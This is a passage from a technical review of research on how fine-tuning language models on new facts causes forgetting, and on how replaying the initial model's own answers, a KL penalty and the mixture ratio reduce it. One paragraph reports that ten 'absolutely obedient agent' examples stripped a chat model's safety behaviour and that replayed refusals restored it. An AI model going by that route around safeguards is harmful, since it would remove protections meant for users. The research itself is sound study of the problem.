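*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training on short answers weakens reasoning. In its experiments, a model learned a reasoning skill from repeated copies of the same worked solutions. The skill was stored in a small added set of weights, which were then trained further on other data. The model kept 59.3% of the skill after training on general instructions, but only 22.5% after training on answers without reasoning. When 6.25% of each batch came from the model's earlier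 training texts, it kept 91.5% and 55.8%, respectively. These losses may be larger than a typical team would see, because a skill learned recently from repeated solutions is probably more fragile than one the model has had since its original instruction tuning. The experiments also did not involve new facts.

### How InstructReplay works

The idea of *InstructReplay* is to let the initial model write the general examples and then keep the trained model close to what the initial model would have written:

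1. Before training, the initial model answers 9,600 general prompts once. The prompts come from a public collection, in equal parts from instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation.
2. Each training step uses 32 fact questions and 32 of the saved general answers.
3. On the fact questions, the model minimises the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$. On the general answers, it minimises a penalty for departing from the initial model's probabilities.

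The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|z_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z_j|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid r_j, z_{j,<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r_j, z_{j,<t})\big)$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_{v}p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

and the whole objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$. Here $M$ is the number of general prompts, $r_j$ is one prompt, $z_j$ is the initial model's saved answer to it, $|z_j|$ is the length of that answer in tokens, and $z_{j,<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The function $p_0$ gives the initial model's probabilities for the next token and stays fixed, while $p_\theta$ gives those of the model in training. The sum over $v$ runs through every token in the vocabulary. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets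 of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The loss weight $\lambda$ was 0.25, the best of four values that Shi and colleagues tried.

For the train problem from the Pellworth training set, the initial model might give probability 0.9 to starting its answer with the working and 0.1 to starting with the arrival time. After some training on short factual answers, these probabilities might shift to 0.5 each. The divergence at that position would then be 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and the next update would push the model back towards showing its working. Before the probabilities shift, the penalty is zero and has no effect on training.

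The penalty acts directly only on the positions in the saved answers and affects other output indirectly, through the shared weights. The choice of prompts therefore largely determines which behaviour survives. The quality of the answers matters less than one might expect, since they serve to record what the model did before. Shi and colleagues did not remove wrong answers, and their 512-token limit cut nearly two fifths of the answers short.

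### Comparing what to replay

To find out which part of the method produces its results, Shi and colleagues varied the replayed data while keeping the loss weight, the number of training steps and the facts the same. They measured learning as the rise in the percentage of 512 fact questions answered correctly, and forgetting as the average fall in score on the five benchmarks, counting any gain as zero.

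| What the model replays | Change on IFEval | Change on HumanEval+ | Learning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | −30.5 | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The fact answers, with the KL penalty | −43.3 | −21.4 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Unprompted samples from the initial model, with the KL penalty | −14.2 | −15.9 | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| The dataset's own answers to the general prompts, as ordinary examples | −7.4 | −10.9 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
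| The initial model's answers to those prompts, as ordinary examples | −4.0 | −5.7 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| The initial model's answers to those prompts, with the KL penalty | −2.6 | −1.0 | 15.5 | 2.4 |

All figures are in percentage points, averaged over the six runs. The choice of replay material barely affected learning, so the choice between kinds of general examples depends on how much each reduces forgetting.

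Applying the penalty to the fact answers helped least, partly because these answers are short and contain only about a tenth as many positions where the penalty can act, and partly because the fact loss changes the model's predictions at those same positions. Unprompted samples are texts that the initial model writes when given only the start-of-text marker. Shi and colleagues matched their length to that of the saved general answers, so the amount of text can't explain why forgetting was almost four times as high with these samples. The samples contain no conversations between a user and an assistant, which is how people use the model.

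Replaying the initial model's answers as ordinary training examples worked almost as well as the KL penalty. A team with standard fine-tuning software can therefore get most of the benefit by having the model answer general prompts before fine-tuning and adding those answers to the training set at a reduced loss weight.

The evidence that a model's own answers are better than the dataset's is good but not conclusive. The ordinary-example rows differ mainly in who wrote the answers, and forgetting averaged 3.1 points with the model's own and 7.5 with the dataset's. SmolLM3 accounts for a good part of this difference, but without it the averages are still 2.4 and 5.8. But on biomedical facts with Qwen3, the dataset's answers did slightly better. Shi and colleagues also resampled the test questions to estimate the uncertainty in learning minus forgetting. The KL method's lead over the dataset's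 answers was distinguishable from zero in only two of the six runs, while its lead over unprompted samples was distinguishable in four.

The SmolLM3 results also show that a poor choice of general examples can damage an ability that training on facts alone leaves intact. When the general examples used the dataset's answers, the model's MMLU accuracy fell by 18.2 points in the engineering run and 12.3 in the biomedical run. About half of the academic answers in the dataset began with an empty block reserved for reasoning, and SmolLM3 learned to start its own answers that way. When Shi and colleagues removed the block and trained again, the model stopped doing this, but its MMLU accuracy did not recover and its accuracy in mathematics got worse. They could not tell whether the remaining cause was other formatting, the quality of the answers or a loss of knowledge.

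The test measures only recall, with each question asking about one taught fact in new wording. For example, a training question asks what effect a nanoparticle form of the drug simvastatin had on the volume of damaged brain tissue compared with the ordinary drug, and the test question asks how the treatment affected that volume. An answer counted as correct if two of three language-model judges found the core fact in it. No question requires combining facts, so the table cannot show which general examples best preserve multi-step reasoning.

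The models also learned fairly little. After training with the KL method, they answered 37–39% of the biomedical questions correctly and 15–17% of the engineering ones (21–24% excluding those the judges could not score). If recall of each fact is independent, a model that recalls 38% of its new facts has both facts for only about 14% of questions that need two, so a two-step test of these models would mostly measure missing facts. Dai and colleagues got recall above 97%, but with 50 passes over the data instead of one. It is not known whether replay would keep general ability steady with that much more training on facts.

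### Why the model's own text is a safe choice

There is a mathematical reason to expect a model's own text to work well. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, start from the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model over whole texts $x$, and split it in two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[\log p_0(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

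$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}$ means the average over texts that the initial model writes. The first term doesn't depend on the trained weights $\theta$, so it doesn't affect training. The second is the ordinary next-token loss on text from the initial model. Ordinary training on such text therefore penalises drift, on average, exactly as the KL term does. The same holds for answers to a fixed set of prompts, which explains why the last two rows of the table are so close.

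The argument fails for text from other sources. The ordinary loss on another author's text is lowest for a model that writes like that author, so it moves the weights away from the initial model as well as away from the short factual answers. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and used pretraining text from a different model family, OLMo 3, as the general data. With the ordinary loss on that text, the model forgot more than it did without replay. With the KL penalty on the same text, it forgot almost nothing, because the penalty only discourages changes in the model's predictions about the text. A team that has to use someone else's data is therefore better off with the KL penalty, though it must run the initial model alongside the one in training.

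Both groups sampled their general data from the initial model without prompts. Marek and colleagues argue that this is the natural way to sample from an assistant model, which has learned to write answers but perhaps not users' questions. They also argue that any hand-picked set of prompts would be unrepresentative. Given only the starting marker, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced text like that in pretraining data, including a medical trial report, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying such samples with the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting.

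That seems to conflict with the results of Shi and colleagues, whose models lost 14 points on IFEval with unprompted samples. But Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which are all multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and the models of Shi and colleagues lost less than one point on MMLU under the same kind of replay. Unprompted samples may well protect knowledge without protecting an assistant's way of answering. The loss weights also differed, since Marek and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 10, all much higher than 0.25.

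What a model writes without a prompt depends on its training, which complicates the choice of general examples. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medical questions and found that its mathematical reasoning declined. Adding text that the model had written without a prompt limited this decline better than LoRA, averaging the old and new weights, or penalising changes to the weights. This text often contained "Wait", a word that such models use when they check their reasoning, so it seems to include some of the behaviour that needed protection. Unprompted text might therefore help to preserve a reasoning model's written multi-step reasoning, although nobody seems to have tested this with new facts. With OLMo-1B, a base model, unprompted text worked better than part of the model's real pretraining data.

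Bansal and Sanghavi also tried having the initial model answer the fine-tuning prompts, but this worked poorly because it meant training on conflicting answers to the same question. For example, when asked who runs Pellworth Pumps, the initial model will make up a name or say it doesn't know, while the fine-tuning data gives the answer "Odile Brandt". General prompts should therefore not overlap with the new facts.

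Replay cannot fully prevent forgetting in a model with little spare capacity, whichever examples are chosen. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model, with 6 million weights, on 100 billion tokens, until it had little capacity left. It could then learn Spanish only by losing some of its English, however strong the penalty. Larger models with the same initial loss forgot less. This limit should rarely matter when adding a few thousand facts. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so SmolLM3-3B can store at least 6 billion bits. A 30-token answer takes at most about 500 bits, so 3,600 facts would need at most about 1.8 million bits, or 0.03% of that capacity.

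### Getting the prompts from the model as well

A team that wants assistant-style examples but has no suitable collection of prompts can have the model write the prompts too. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with an instruction like one a user might write. They collected 100,000 instructions this way, many involving code, mathematics or reasoning. At least one large assistant model can therefore write users' questions, despite the doubts of Marek and colleagues.

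Ding and Wang then had three models, including Llama, write three answers each to every instruction. The same three models graded all nine answers, and the answer with the highest average grade went into the training set. They mixed this general data with medical question-answer data, 83% general and 17% medical, and compared the result with eight public instruction datasets mixed with the medical data in the same proportion. The initial model averaged 39.00 on four general benchmarks. The average was 39.21 with the reconstructed data and between 35.91 and 38.81 with the public datasets.

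The clearest differences were in mathematics. The initial model solved 23.3% of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and training with the reconstructed data left that unchanged. Training with four of the public datasets, GenQA, OpenHermes 1, OpenHermes 2.5 and Tulu V2 Mix, lowered it to between 15% and 17%. Ding and Wang suggest that many public datasets contain too much ordinary conversation and too little hard reasoning. General data made up 83% of the mixture, so it may have caused much of the loss. The results of Marek and colleagues on substitute text and those of Shi and colleagues on the dataset's answers also suggest this.

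One of Ding and Wang's results doesn't fit with *InstructReplay*. When they used a single answer from Llama to each instruction, the average was 38.81, the same as for the best public dataset (Evol-Instruct). Letting Llama choose the best of its own three answers gave 39.06, and the committee's choice gave 39.21. This suggests that better answers matter more than faithful ones, but the differences are a few tenths of a point on one model, and Ding and Wang report no repeated runs. They also give no medical scores and no result for training on medical data alone, so their results don't show how much general ability the model would have lost without the general examples, or whether it learned the medical material. For small models, the model's own answers are the better default, because Shi and colleagues found larger differences. Having the model choose among several of its own answers takes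 little extra compute and is worth testing.

### Is the forgetting shallow?

If training on facts mostly changes how a model answers, its earlier abilities should be easy to recover. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this in a setting similar to teaching new facts. They pretrained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about details such as their birthdays and employers. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

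To find out whether the model had lost the knowledge, they took saved copies from different points in training, briefly retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining never mentioned the people in the test, so a model that had forgotten them could not have answered. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copies from the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the second stage. Almost all of the apparent loss was therefore in the model's ability to retrieve what it knew.

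Replay doesn't completely prevent the loss, even though recovery is easy. Mixing 20% of the original questions into the second stage left accuracy on the original people at 77%, and mixing in 50% raised it only to 81%. With examples that the model generated itself, accuracy was only about 19%. Fewer than a fifth of the generated examples passed a check for valid format, duplicates and agreement with the real data, and nearly half appeared to be invented. These results are a reason not to rely on generated examples to preserve particular facts. They matter less for general instruction examples, which mainly serve to preserve a way of working and come from a much more capable model.

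A model can lose and regain its safety behaviour in the same way. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that described it as an absolutely obedient agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on the original model's refusals of ten harmful requests, and the score rose to about 99%. The prompts in *InstructReplay* have no safety category, and Shi and colleagues note that they did not test whether replay preserves safety. A team that needs its model to keep refusing certain requests should probably include some of those requests, with the initial model's refusals, among the general examples.

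Ordinary post-training also seems to do less harm than experiments on forgetting might suggest. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 released models with the versions they came from, on 12 benchmarks. They measured forgetting as the share of questions that the earlier version got right and the later version got wrong. Overall forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but it rose sharply for questions about culture and general knowledge. Some of it was again due to answer format, as models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program or gave a number where the test required a letter.

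Their method shows why the stable MMLU average in the *InstructReplay* experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. An average can stay the same while a model loses some facts and gains others. Lucky guesses also produce apparent losses, which Harmon and colleagues estimate as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training and $k$ is the number of options. If a model scores 60% both times on four-option questions, chance alone should turn about 5% of its answers from right to wrong. Shi and colleagues used 285 MMLU questions and report only the averages, so their result rules out a large general loss of knowledge but not the loss of particular facts. Such losses do occur, as Shi's experiments with replacement facts showed. Harmon and colleagues caution that even their own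 counts cannot separate a lost fact from one that the model has merely become worse at producing.

The quick collapse after training on facts seems shallow. If a few examples of a behaviour can restore it, covering every kind of work the model must still do is probably more important than having many examples of each. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models trained for reasoning, where those trained on narrow coding data consistently forgot more than those trained on a broad mixture. For Pellworth Pumps, a sensible set would include the five kinds of prompt that Shi and colleagues used, some requests that the model should refuse, and two-step questions about people and places it already knows, all with answers from the initial model. The two-step questions are an untested addition, but they would give the model practice in writing out the steps that the Turku question requires.

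## Setting the ratio of general examples to new facts

A small share of general examples seems to prevent most of the forgetting, and a model can still learn a few thousand facts when nine tenths of the training text is general, so the acceptable range is probably wide. The range is hard to determine from the literature because researchers measure the ratio in different units, and two mixtures with the same stated ratio can differ tenfold in how much weight they give the facts. The studies in this section measured recall, loss on held-out text or general ability, but none tested multi-step use of the new facts.

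### One mixture, several ratios

Answers in the *InstructReplay* data are about 30 tokens long for new facts and 340 for general instructions. If a mixture has one general example for each new-fact example, facts supply 30 of every 370 answer tokens, or about 8%. How much they count in training depends on how the software averages the loss.

| How the software computes the loss | Facts' share of the total weight |
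|---|---|
| Average over all answer tokens | 30 / 370 = 8% |
| Average over all answer tokens, general tokens weighted 0.25 | 30 / (30 + 85) = 26% |
| Average over examples | 1 / 2 = 50% |
| Average over examples, general examples weighted 0.25 | 1 / 1.25 = 80% |

All four rows describe a one-to-one mixture by example. A one-to-one mixture by tokens would need about 11 fact examples for each general one (340 / 30).

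Shi and colleagues used the setup in the last row. If a team copies their one-to-one ratio and loss weight of 0.25 into software that averages over tokens, facts will make up 26% of the loss instead of 80%. Reaching 80% with token averaging and no reduced weight would take about 45 fact examples for each general answer, since 45 × 30 tokens is 80% of the 1,690 total. A training set with 9,600 fact examples would then have only about 210 general answers, too few to cover instruction following, mathematics, code and the other abilities the model has to keep. It is probably better to use thousands of different general answers and weight each of their tokens at about 0.02, which also gives 80%.

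Token shares can also shift unintentionally. Shi and colleagues used the same recipe in all six runs, but fact answers averaged about 37 tokens for engineering and 22 for biomedicine, and the length of the general answers depended on which model wrote them. As a result, facts supplied between 5.6% and 10.6% of the answer tokens. The facts' share of the weight stayed at 80% in every run because Shi and colleagues averaged over examples.

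The same ratio can also describe general examples added to the fact examples or general examples that replace some of them. Shi and colleagues added 32 general answers to the 32 fact questions in each training step, so the model saw every fact as often as it would have without replay. If a team instead keeps 32 examples per step and makes half of them general, the model sees each fact half as often over the same number of steps. Recall may then fall because the model sees fewer repetitions, even if the general examples themselves don't reduce it.

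A loss term's share of the total weight doesn't determine how much it affects the model at a given point in training, because the KL penalty starts at zero whatever its weight, and the loss on a memorised fact is close to zero.

### How little general data is enough

Shi and colleagues varied the loss weight on their general instruction data for two of their models on the engineering facts. They kept everything else fixed, including the one-to-one ratio by example and the 300 training steps. Learning and forgetting are in points and are measured as in the comparison of replay data.

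| Loss weight on general data | Facts' share of the weight | SmolLM3: learning | SmolLM3: forgetting | Qwen3: learning | Qwen3: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.6 | 25.1 | 8.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.3 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Giving general data a weight of 0.25, rather than leaving it out, removed 81% of the forgetting in SmolLM3 and 93% in Qwen3. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 4 changed forgetting by less than half a point, which is well within the variation between repeated runs. When Shi and colleagues trained each model three times at 0.25, forgetting had a standard deviation of 1.6 points for SmolLM3 and 1.8 for Qwen3. The clearest drawback of a heavy weight is that Qwen3 learned a quarter less at 4 than at 0.25, although the difference was 13 of 512 questions.

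They chose a weight of 0.25 because it gave the highest learning minus forgetting for both models. For Qwen3, the score at 0.25 was 8.6 in the run used for the comparison but averaged 5.8 over three runs, below the single-run scores of 6.6 at weight 1 and 6.3 at weight 4. The sweep is therefore good evidence for using some general data but weak evidence for any particular weight between 0.25 and 4. They tried no weights between 0 and 0.25, so a smaller weight might also be enough. Shi and colleagues say they also tuned the number of general examples per fact example, but they report results only for a one-to-one ratio.

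A rough calculation helps to explain why the weight matters so little. Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's weights since the start of fine-tuning. For small changes, the KL penalty is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ records how strongly each change in the weights alters the model's predictions on the saved general answers. Suppose the facts push the weights with a steady force $g$. The push and the penalty balance where

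$$\lambda H \delta = g$$

so in the directions that affect general answers, the drift is proportional to $1/\lambda$. In directions that do not affect them, $H$ is zero and the model can move freely to store facts. That would explain why learning suffers so little.

By the same reasoning, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 should cut the harmful drift by a factor of 16 and reduce forgetting with it, but forgetting fell only slightly. SmolLM3 lost 11 points on the Python benchmark at weights 0.25 and 1, and 9 points at weight 4. Its losses on MMLU at the same weights were 4.6, 4.6 and 3.5 points. The approximation may be poor, and 300 steps may be too few to reach the balance. It is also likely that the forgetting that remains at 0.25 comes from behaviour that the general examples don't protect. A team that still sees forgetting at a modest weight should probably change its general examples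 before it adds more of them.

The other main evidence for small amounts comes from a study that used plain text about known facts instead of instruction data. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then continued pretraining on biographies of 20,000 new people, mixed with various amounts of text about the first group.

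Their theory concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer, in which each word of a sentence lends support to certain answers. Let $r$ be the share of new text in the mixture. In their analysis, the support that a word $s$ gives to an answer $o$ settles near

$$P_s(o) = (1-r)\,P_s^{\text{old}}(o) + r\,P_s^{\text{new}}(o)$$

where $P_s^{\text{old}}(o)$ is how often $o$ was the answer when $s$ appeared in the old text, and $P_s^{\text{new}}(o)$ is the same for the new text. Suppose the old text says that Willy Brandt was born in Lübeck and the new text says that Odile Brandt was born in Turku. Without replay, $r = 1$, the first term vanishes, and "Brandt" ends up supporting only Turku. With 10% replay, "Brandt" keeps a tenth of its support for Lübeck. The first name can then decide between the two, provided that the replayed text keeps "Willy" tied to Lübeck.

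The analysis also implies that penalising changes to the weights, a common alternative to replay, only slows forgetting, because old facts are still missing from the data that determine where training ends up. The experiments support this. Pythia gave the right first token for about 9% of old facts with or without the penalty. Qwen did so for 25% without the penalty and 13–23% with it.

Replay worked far better. The table shows the percentage of facts for which Qwen2.5-0.5B produced the right first token or the exact answer when old text made up 10% of the mixture.

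| Old text in the mixture | Old facts: first token | Old facts: exact | New facts: exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 65 |
| One real biography of every old person | 94 | 78 | 84 |
| Two real biographies of half the old people | 83 | 60 | 82 |
| Text about old people that the model generated | 65 | 45 | 75 |

Raising the share of real biographies from 10% to 33% brought no further benefit, with first-token accuracy on old facts at 95% and exact accuracy at 76%. The model recalled new facts better with replay, but this is weak evidence that replay helps learning. Wang and colleagues stopped training once the model reached a set accuracy on the new people, so runs with replay may have been longer.

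Coverage mattered more than quantity, since the amount of replayed text is about the same in the second and third rows. The third row also suggests that replay protects facts it does not contain. If the replayed half of the people did as well as in the second row, the other half must have scored about 72% on first tokens and 41% on exact answers, compared with 25% and 5% without replay. That fits the evidence from Zheng and colleagues that a model loses the ability to retrieve old facts before it loses the facts themselves. A small sample of old text may be enough to preserve that ability.

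The 10% figure depends on the quality of the replayed text. Wang and colleagues generated theirs by taking the pieces of the new text that the model attended to most and having the original model continue them from memory. With Pythia, the smaller model, first-token accuracy on old facts was only 22% at 10% replay and rose to 56% at 50%. With simpler ways of generating the text, fully trained Pythia models never exceeded 21% accuracy, even at 50% replay. More replay can partly make up for text that states few old facts correctly, but a larger share of poor text may help very little.

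Wang and colleagues succeeded with mixtures in which 10% of the tokens were old text, while Shi and colleagues succeeded with about 90% general text. Both kept forgetting low, and their models learned the new facts about as well as, or better than, without replay. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues replayed plain statements of old facts and Shi and colleagues replayed assistant answers, but they suggest that no single share is correct.

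### When general text crowds out the facts

Above a certain share of the training mixture, general text can stop a model from learning the facts at all. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found this threshold in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by pretraining models from scratch on plain web text mixed with biographies of invented people. They varied the share of biographies, $r$, and measured recall by testing whether the model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

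A model with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10–25% of the mixture. Its accuracy improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up as much as 30% of the mixture, and about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

When Gu and colleagues extended training at a 20% share of biographies to 512 billion tokens, both models still recalled almost nothing, even though the smaller one had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. As the share $r$ fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to $1/r$ at high shares, and exponentially or faster below about 40%.

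They explain this as competition for limited capacity. Let $M$ be the model's capacity in bits, which is roughly proportional to its number of weights, and suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity as

$$L_{\text{web}}(M) = C + A\,M^{-\gamma}$$

where $C$, $A$ and $\gamma$ are constants. One more bit spent on web text lowers the loss on the whole mixture by $(1-r)A\gamma M^{-\gamma-1}$. One more bit spent on a fact lowers it by $rp$, where $p$ is the fact's frequency within the biographies. A model that minimises the total loss therefore stores the fact only if

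$$rp > (1-r)\,A\gamma\,M^{-(\gamma+1)}$$

The product $rp$ is the frequency of the fact in the whole mixture. When $r$ is small, the threshold frequency is thus

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\gamma+1}}$$

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues mixed 10,000 biographies into web text, making up 1% of the mix, with some groups of people appearing much more often. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted from how loss on web text falls with size. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often facts appear in pretraining text.

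If all facts are equally common, $p$ is one divided by the number of facts, so a team can get above the threshold by teaching fewer of them. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-weight model. It learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies when given all of them, but when they discarded half, it learned 37% of the original set, or about three quarters of those they kept. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

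The effect also appeared in continued pretraining, which is closer to fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 410 million weights on data that was 10% Wikipedia biographies, and it learned four times as many facts when they discarded half of the biographies. Adding one-line versions of the biographies, so that each fact appeared more often in the same number of tokens, raised the number of facts learned up to twentyfold.

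The threshold is unlikely to matter when a team fine-tunes a model with billions of weights on a few thousand facts. The 70-million-weight model needed a share of about 30% for 320,000 biographies. Scaling from there with the measured exponent gives a threshold of less than 0.01% of the tokens for 3,600 facts and 3 billion weights. This extrapolation is very rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about a thousand to rule out a share of 8%. General answers written by the initial model also contain almost nothing new for it to store, unlike web text in pretraining, so they should compete little with the facts for capacity. The results of Shi and colleagues fit this, since their models learned as much with replay as without it, even when fact answers made up as little as 6% of the tokens.

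When a fine-tuned model recalls few of its new facts, the cause is more likely to be too little training on those facts than too much general data. Shi and colleagues trained their models for one pass over the data, and those models recalled far fewer facts than the ones Dai and colleagues trained for 50 passes. More passes over the facts, with general examples alongside, should therefore improve recall more than cutting the general share. Similarly, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in work on mixtures of skills that the amount of data matters more than the ratio.

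The capacity explanation may matter more for small models that run on devices such as phones, or when a team wants to teach hundreds of thousands of facts. In those cases, a good test is to train once on a quarter of the facts while keeping their overall share of the training mix the same. If the model recalls nearly all of the quarter but almost none of the full set, the facts in the full set are below the threshold.

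Gu and colleagues also took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document that mentions slopes with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points. Models again learned the skill only above a certain share of worked examples or a certain model size. Gu and colleagues call this a reasoning task, but the model applies a learned procedure to numbers in the question, so we can't infer from the result how the mixture affects reasoning with stored facts.

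### When general text helps with the new material

Replay can also improve performance in the domain a team is fine-tuning for. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million weights on generic web text, then fine-tuned each on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. In some runs they mixed fresh, plain web text into fine-tuning and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same. They measured the loss on held-out text from the target domain.

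They express the gain as data efficiency:

$$E = \frac{\hat{L}_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(L_{\text{replay}}(D)\big)}{\hat{L}_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(L_{\text{standard}}(D)\big)}$$

$L_{\text{replay}}(D)$ and $L_{\text{standard}}(D)$ are the losses after fine-tuning on $D$ target tokens with and without replay. The curve $\hat{L}_{\text{ref}}$, fitted to a series of reference runs, predicts the loss from the amount of target data, and its inverse converts a loss back into an amount of data. A value of $E = 1.87$ means that fine-tuning without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss.

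With the best share of web text for each domain, the gain was 1.09 times for code and between 1.49 and 1.87 times for the other two. Code also tolerated the least replay of web text, probably because that text contains almost no code. Replay helped most when the model had seen no target data in pretraining. It no longer helped when Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the target data into pretraining.

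They then tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on web navigation demonstrations and replayed general instruction data. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and adding instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%. Replaying demonstrations from a different web navigation task helped less, even though these look more relevant. In another test, they trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying English-heavy web text raised accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. Many replay shares helped in that test, which again suggests that the acceptable range is wide. Replay also lengthens training if the amount of target data stays fixed. Devoting a share $\rho$ of the steps to general data then takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so a share of one half doubles the training time.

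Wang and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained models on 1 billion tokens of mostly legal text. Without replay, a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 24% on MMLU's law questions and 22% on the rest, which is about the level of guessing. With replay text it had generated itself, the model scored 31% and 40%. Here, replay seems to have improved the law score mainly by keeping the model functional.

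Replay may not help a model learn new facts in the same way, even though new facts are absent from pretraining and Kotha and Liang saw the largest gains on data that were rare there. They measured how well a model predicts new text in a domain, where a small sample can mislead it. They suggest that standard fine-tuning does worse partly because models overfit such samples, and partly because training is briefly unstable when the data change. But a fact like Odile Brandt's birthplace cannot be predicted from other examples, so the team wants the model to fit the training data closely. Overfitting could still be a problem if the model recalled a fact only in response to the sentence it trained on, but Shi and colleagues tested recall in new wording and found that replay made practically no difference.

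### Known facts in the mixture

General data can also include facts that the model already knows, in the same question-and-answer form as the new ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues studied fine-tuning sets with both kinds of fact. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and make up more false answers after learning the unknown ones. The share of unknown facts is therefore a separate setting with its own risk.

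A team needs a rule for deciding which facts the model already knows. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), a study of adding facts with LoRA, treats a fact as a question and its answer, and counts it as known if the model can answer the question correctly. The rule is simple, but its result depends on how the question is worded. A model may fail to answer "Who runs Pellworth Pumps?" but succeed when the question mentions the company's products.

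Wang and colleagues' replay of biographies in effect mixed known and unknown facts, and it protected the known facts very well. But known facts in short answers are unlikely to protect an assistant's other abilities, just as applying the KL penalty to the fact answers did little for Shi and colleagues' models. They may even reinforce the habit of answering briefly.

It is therefore best to count known-fact examples separately from general instruction examples. Suppose a training set has 80 new-knowledge examples, 10 known-fact examples and 10 general ones. If each fact answer has 30 tokens and each general answer has 340, new facts make up 39% of the answer tokens, known facts 5% and general examples 56%. The known facts add very little training time, and they might help with multi-step questions that combine an old fact with a new one. To answer "Which river runs through Odile Brandt's birthplace?",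 the model must have learned the new fact that Brandt was born in Turku and kept the old fact that the Aura runs through Turku. No experiment seems to have tested whether adding known facts improves answers to such questions.

### Letting an algorithm set the mixture

Several methods adjust a mixture automatically during training. According to Kotha and Liang, most of them estimate at each stage which part of the data would help most and give it more weight. They argue that this is short-sighted when target data are limited, because the algorithm uses the best data early, even though the most relevant data work best at the end. An algorithm that follows the loss would also reduce the weight on a new fact as soon as the model had memorised it, but Dai and colleagues found that some models need many more passes before they can combine that fact with another.

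Another approach adjusts the loss weight. RAFT, which Shi and colleagues tested for comparison, rewrites the fact answers and penalises departures from the initial model's predictions. It keeps running averages of the loss on the facts, $m_{\text{new}}$, and of the penalty, $m_{\text{KL}}$, and sets the weight on the penalty to

$$w = \frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{KL}}}$$

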